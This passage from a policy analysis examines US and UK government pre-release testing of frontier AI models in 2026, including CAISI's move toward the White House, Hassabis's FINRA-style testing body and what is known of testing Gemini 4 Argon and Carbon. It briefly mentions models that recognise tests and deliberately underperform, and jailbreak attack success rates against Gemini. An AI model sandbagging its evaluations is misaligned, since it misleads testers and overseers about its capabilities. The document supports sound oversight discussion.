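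The request concerned the order of testing and did not permanently bar UK AISI. But a company close to its release date may have no time for a second government to test its model, and testing after release cannot change what the company releases. UK AISI had typically tested such models before release, and in 2024 it did so alongside its US counterpart, so the request reversed a practice that had served both well.

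No report names Google as having received the same request. A senior US official told Politico that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", on the grounds that the developers were American companies. Taken literally, that would include Google's leading models. But officials describing a disputed decision have a reason to make it sound routine, and Politico's sources identified only two companies. The official's reasoning also fits Google DeepMind less clearly, because it is based in London, though an American company owns it.

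The question matters more for Google than for the other two because UK AISI is the only government tester that Google has regularly named. Google's memorandum with UK AISI is not legally binding, so the company could have complied with an American request without breaking it. It is possible that Google received such a request, perhaps even likely if the official was describing a real policy, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

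On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the policy, and that American developers could again give Britain early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), Reuters' account in the Straits Times, again mentions only OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of the developers affected. Neither company nor Trump's representatives immediately commented. Google would have been free to share models with UK AISI after the reversal, whether or not anyone had asked it to wait.

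The companies' cooperation was also "voluntary" only in a loose sense. The White House cited no law, and the companies apparently went along. But a firm that sells to the government and has just watched officials shut down a competitor's model would find it hard to refuse a request from the national cyber director.

### CAISI's officials move towards the White House

Reuters, citing The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. By then CAISI had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

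A Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage CAISI six months earlier, or around April. If so, Cairncross may already have been helping to run the office when he told it to stop publishing. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

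CAISI was in a poor position to resist the White House's larger role in testing. Its director, Chris Fall, had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Critics feared that the White House might soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the office more attention and perhaps more money. That attention would matter, because a finding about Gemini is of little use if nobody with authority reads it. There is no evidence that anyone has altered a result, but the critics' concern is hard to dismiss because one of the two officials in charge had already stopped the office from publishing, and outsiders would have no original report to compare with an altered one.

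### Hassabis's proposal for a separate testing body

In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different arrangement, in which a US-led standards body would independently test the most advanced models for national security threats before release. The Financial Times reported the proposal on 14 July, and PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarised it. The body would test for dangerous capabilities and cybersecurity risks, and check whether users could get around a model's safeguards. It would cover American and foreign models, both closed ones and those that anyone can download. Hassabis hoped it could become the basis for international standards. He thought human-level AI was probably only a few years away, which left a "precious window" to set up oversight.

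His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Firms that sell securities to the public generally have to belong to it. Their fees pay for most of its work, and it can fine members or put them out of business by expelling them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

A close copy of FINRA would differ from CAISI in its funding, powers and independence. Developers would have to join and pay, so the body could have far more than $10 million a year and would not depend on Congress. A company that refused to submit a model could face a penalty. The testers would not work for the White House, so the national cyber director could not quietly tell them to stop publishing. These features are inferred from the comparison with FINRA, and PYMNTS does not report that Hassabis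 asked for each of them. He may have meant something weaker, such as a body that writes common tests but cannot punish companies. Compulsory membership would almost certainly need a law.

The most serious objection is that Google would be one of the largest fee-paying members of the body that judged its models, and might help choose that body's leaders. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and policy group, favours assessors that receive no funding from the developers they assess, for this reason. Defenders of the FINRA model can answer that compulsory fees are safer than ordinary contracts, because a company cannot stop paying a tester that gives it a bad result. A government supervisor could also overrule a body that was too lenient, but this would require a strong supervisor, and CAISI as it stood in 2026 would not have been one.

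The proposal seems to underestimate the problem of foreign models. An American body cannot make a Chinese laboratory hand over an unreleased model, and nobody can recall a model's weights once a company has put them online. The body could still do useful work after such models are released, by testing them the same day, as CAISI does, and warning American businesses about them.

Smaller developers might also suspect that Google wants rules only large companies can afford. Google already pays outside testers and employs many of its own, so a common requirement would cost it relatively little. Setting fees that rise with revenue and testing only the most capable models would help. Even so, the largest members would know the most and would probably have the most influence over the tests.

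A private body would also struggle with tests that depend on classified information. It could employ people with security clearances or leave those tests to agencies such as the NSA. If it left them to agencies, it would take over only part of CAISI's job, and the tests that outsiders find hardest to check would stay within government.

Hassabis's proposal is therefore strongest on funding and on getting every American developer to take part, and weaker on independence from the industry. Still, the head of Google DeepMind was asking for more testing than the government then required, two months after his company signed a voluntary agreement.

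### Whether the public could check the results

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, by Mingyan (Iris) Liu. The paper objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a given model meets it, leaving nobody outside the process able to catch a mistake.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint research centres such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory as third-party assessors. The government funds these centres and restricts their outside work, so they have no stake in whether a model crosses the threshold. They already have secure buildings and staff with clearances. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in the federal programme for approving cloud services. She also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners, since a company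 that receives a powerful model weeks before its competitors gains an advantage.

This would make the assessments more reliable but would do little to help the public check them. The centres would work inside the classified system, so readers who now have to trust the NSA would have to trust a contractor too. The contractor's independence is also limited, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would appoint the assessors and already pays for much of their work. Publishing the criteria for trusted partners would clearly improve openness, but it would not reveal how any model performed.

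There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Developers could train a model on published tasks and so inflate or disguise its score, and the NSA may base some tasks on unpatched software flaws.

None of this is a reason for the government to conceal which companies take part or whether it tested a given model before release. It could publish the dates of a test, the version tested and the general subjects without revealing any of the tasks. The case for publishing overall scores is less clear, but CAISI published some for Mythos Preview in July, a month after the reported halt, and it is hard to see why publishing a score for Gemini would be more dangerous.

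The 2024 reports are the best argument for publishing more, because they were detailed enough for a careful reader to notice the two conflicting hacking scores for o1. If the NSA made the same mistake in a classified assessment of a Gemini model, Google might notice it, but only if the NSA showed Google the figures.

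## September to November 2026: what is known of US testing of Gemini 4

When Google announced its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026, it said it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models. It reportedly said the same four weeks later about a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon. These appear to be the first public statements linking a particular Gemini model to US government access before release. Accounts of the statements do not mention CAISI or when access began. No US agency is known to have commented on either model, and no government test results for either are public.

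### Two models released in stages

Google gave both models to selected cyber defenders first, meaning organisations that protect important computer systems. General release came 13 days after each announcement.

| Date in 2026 | Release |
|---|---|
| 30 September | Google announces Argon and begins giving it to selected cyber defenders |
| 13 October | Argon opens to developers and to paying subscribers |
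| 28 October | Google announces Carbon, at first for selected cyber defenders only |
| 10 November | Carbon opens to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers |

Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, presented Argon, the first model, as one for coding, office work and cyber defence in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Digital Journal reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that Google would withhold Argon from the public for the time being. Franzen gives the date of Argon's wider release in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (2026), and Kavukcuoglu announced Carbon's release in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026).

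The defenders had slightly less than 13 days' head start with Carbon. Deutscher (2026) wrote on 28 October, in *Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades*, that the defenders would get the model "later this week".

Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes the scheme through which defenders receive the models. The scheme is easy to confuse with government testing because it is meant for governments as well as healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. A US agency could therefore have used Gemini 4 as a Fairwind partner without evaluating it.

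A partner uses the model to find and fix security holes in its own systems. Google checks the organisation's background, allows only the partner's security staff to use the model, and requires the partner to keep track of what they do with it. The staff may reverse-engineer software or simulate attacks, but only for defence or academic research. A government tester instead wants to know how much the model would help an attacker.

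### What Google said about the US process

*Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Google was taking part in the government's "voluntary process for pre-release model access". *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) gives nearly the same account.

The evidence for Carbon is weaker. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, a page in a directory of software companies, reports that Google was taking part in the voluntary process for "pre-release model testing". A directory is not an ideal source, but the page's account of Carbon's price, announcement date and limited release matches Franzen's, so it is probably based on Google's announcement.

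All three are paraphrases, and TrustList may have changed "access" to "testing" itself. The difference matters because an agency can receive a model but lack the time or staff to test it properly.

Google was most likely referring to the framework that the White House completed in August. The June executive order provides for government access before a developer gives a model to trusted partners, and Google mentioned the process when it announced that it was giving Argon to such partners. Google had commented on a draft of the framework in the summer. If this is right, the announcement is Google's first known public statement that it had joined.

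But Google's May agreement with CAISI also provides for voluntary access before release, so Google could have meant that agreement or both arrangements. Claims Journal named CAISI as the reviewer in May, while the September accounts refer only to the US government. That wording fits a framework shared among several agencies slightly better, but this is weak evidence because reporters may have shortened what Google wrote.

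What the government could have tested depends on which process Google meant. The framework covers only hacking, so if Google submitted Argon only under the framework, nobody in the US government may have checked whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

CAISI probably had some way to access both models, since there is no sign that the May agreement had ended and CAISI reportedly has a role in the framework. This is an inference, and no public evidence shows that CAISI staff tested either model.

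The table grades the evidence that the US government had access to each model or tested it.

| Kind of evidence | Argon | Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Official US statement | None known | None known |
| Google statement | Takes part in the voluntary process, as paraphrased by Zorz and Mills | Takes part in the voluntary process, as paraphrased by TrustList |
| Press reporting that does not rely on Google | None known | None known |
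| US test result | None known | None known |

The lack of an official statement is weak evidence that no tests took place, because the government has kept the framework itself secret and a short notice about Gemini 4 could have gone unnoticed.

### Whether the government had the models first

Nobody has reported that Google used the full 30 days that the June order allows before a model goes to trusted partners. If it did, the government would have received Argon on 31 August and Carbon on 28 September, 43 days before each model's general release and, in Carbon's case, two days before Google announced Argon. Google could equally have handed over each model a day or two before the trusted partners got it.

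It is also possible that the government got access to the model only after the defenders did. Google's public statement on 30 September that it "is" taking part would be true whether the testers had started in August or were about to start. "Pre-release" could mean before the limited release or before the general one.

Tulsee Doshi, head of Gemini products at Google DeepMind, told Axios that Google employees had been trying Argon on hard problems "in recent weeks". A working version therefore existed some time before the announcement, so it would have been practical to give the government early access.

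The order of events matters because, Zorz reports, Google was giving the defenders and its own internal teams a version of Argon without cyber guardrails. A government test completed before 30 September could have helped Google decide whether that version was safe to give to outsiders. A test completed between then and 13 October would have been too late for that, but it could still have improved the public version, whose guardrails Google was adjusting in response to early testers.

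No account establishes which version the government got. Google had already prepared one without cyber guardrails, so supplying it would have been easy.

Even a full 30 days might barely be enough to test models like these. Google raised its model's limit for one response from 64,000 tokens (pieces of words) to 1 million, according to Zorz, and Franzen quotes Google as saying that its teams had seen Carbon "run for days". Testers with enough computers can keep the running time manageable by running all 400 attempts of the US institute's 2024 hacking test at once, but reading the results is harder. If each attempt produced a million tokens, the records would total roughly 300 million words, and the security specialists who read o1's attempts could have sampled only a tiny part of that.

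It is also unclear what access Britain had to Argon. Google announced the model six days after the report that the White House wanted American tests to come before British ones. The reported reversal of that policy came two days before Argon's general release. There is no direct evidence that officials made the same request to Google, but if they did, UK AISI might have had very little time with the finished model before its public release.

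### External testing in the Argon safety report

Google published much more safety documentation with Argon's general release than with its announcement. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced Google's approach on 13 October in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, runs to more than 90 pages.

Its table of contents lists a general section called "Independent External Safety Testing", followed by "Working with Other Third Parties". There are further sections on external testing under three kinds of misuse:

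- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cybersecurity
- harmful manipulation

Judging by the page numbers, none of these sections is longer than about two pages. The US and British institutes wrote much more about their tests of Claude and o1 in 2024, when they published full technical reports.

The testers' names are not in the headings, so it is unclear from the headings alone whether CAISI, UK AISI or another government body took part. It is also unclear what access the testers had, whether Google removed any safeguards for them, or what they found. Some of these details may be in the sections themselves, and a government tester could appear under either of the two general headings. Google has tended to leave outside testers unnamed in the past, but it may have named them in this document.

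The contents page supports treating Fairwind as separate from testing. Google lists the programme under "Trusted Access", in the chapter on safety and security mitigations, and puts all the external testing in a different chapter, on frontier safety.

The part on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also includes a section headed "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance", which concerns whether a model recognises a test and does worse on purpose. A model that did this would score misleadingly low in CAISI's tests as well as Google's.

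Zorz adds that internal and external red teams had tested Argon's safeguards against cyber misuse and against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google may have hired the external teams, so this is not evidence of a government test. Carbon was less well documented when it first appeared because, according to Franzen, Google had not yet released a technical report on it.

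### Test results and release dates

The public results on Gemini 4's hacking ability come mainly from Google. Google reported scores of 68% for Argon and 71% for Carbon on CWE-bench, which measures how well a model fixes security vulnerabilities. Carbon also scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding weak points in complex software, and 54.8% on ExploitGym. TrustList notes that Google ran Carbon's three security tests without guardrails. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) called the model's cybersecurity abilities state-of-the-art.

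These scores make it plausible that both models are capable enough at hacking to fall under the August framework. But the framework's threshold is unpublished, and the government may measure something quite different.

Outside tests can give a different impression of a model from the company's own. Google reported that Carbon makes about half as many unsupported claims as Argon in internal testing. Franzen reports that an independent test of factual knowledge found a higher hallucination rate for Carbon, meaning that it made things up more often. Both can be true because the tests differ, but someone who saw only Google's figure would expect Carbon to be more reliable. Outsiders have been able to make such comparisons themselves since Carbon's general release on 10 November. They cannot measure how well Carbon hacks with its guardrails removed unless Google supplies that version, which is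 a good reason to want a government tester's figures.

Carbon's resistance to hijacking is also worth checking. Google reported that no attack succeeded against it on a benchmark from Gray Swan, the company behind the public contest in which 8.5% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro had succeeded. Comparing the two results may overstate the improvement, because contest participants could keep adapting their attacks, which makes for a harder test than a fixed set. CAISI was due to receive all the contest data, so it could try the successful attacks on Carbon, but it has not published any such test.

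No government test is known to have changed either model or moved a release date. Google said it staged Argon's release because of the model's capabilities, and Carbon's so that it could "gather feedback" and improve the guardrails first. Some of that feedback could have come from the government, but no account of either release attributes a change to it. The identical 13-day gaps look more like a planned schedule than a reaction to a bad result, although two releases are too few to be confident.

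In May, the month of the CAISI agreement, Sundar Pichai said that Google's next major model would come out in June. Most observers expected Gemini 3.5 Pro, which never appeared. Mills reports that poor morale at Google DeepMind was part of the reason for the delay and does not mention a government test. A developer can announce that it has cancelled a model over a security problem, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before Argon came out, but Google is not known to have given such a reason for Gemini 3.5 Pro.
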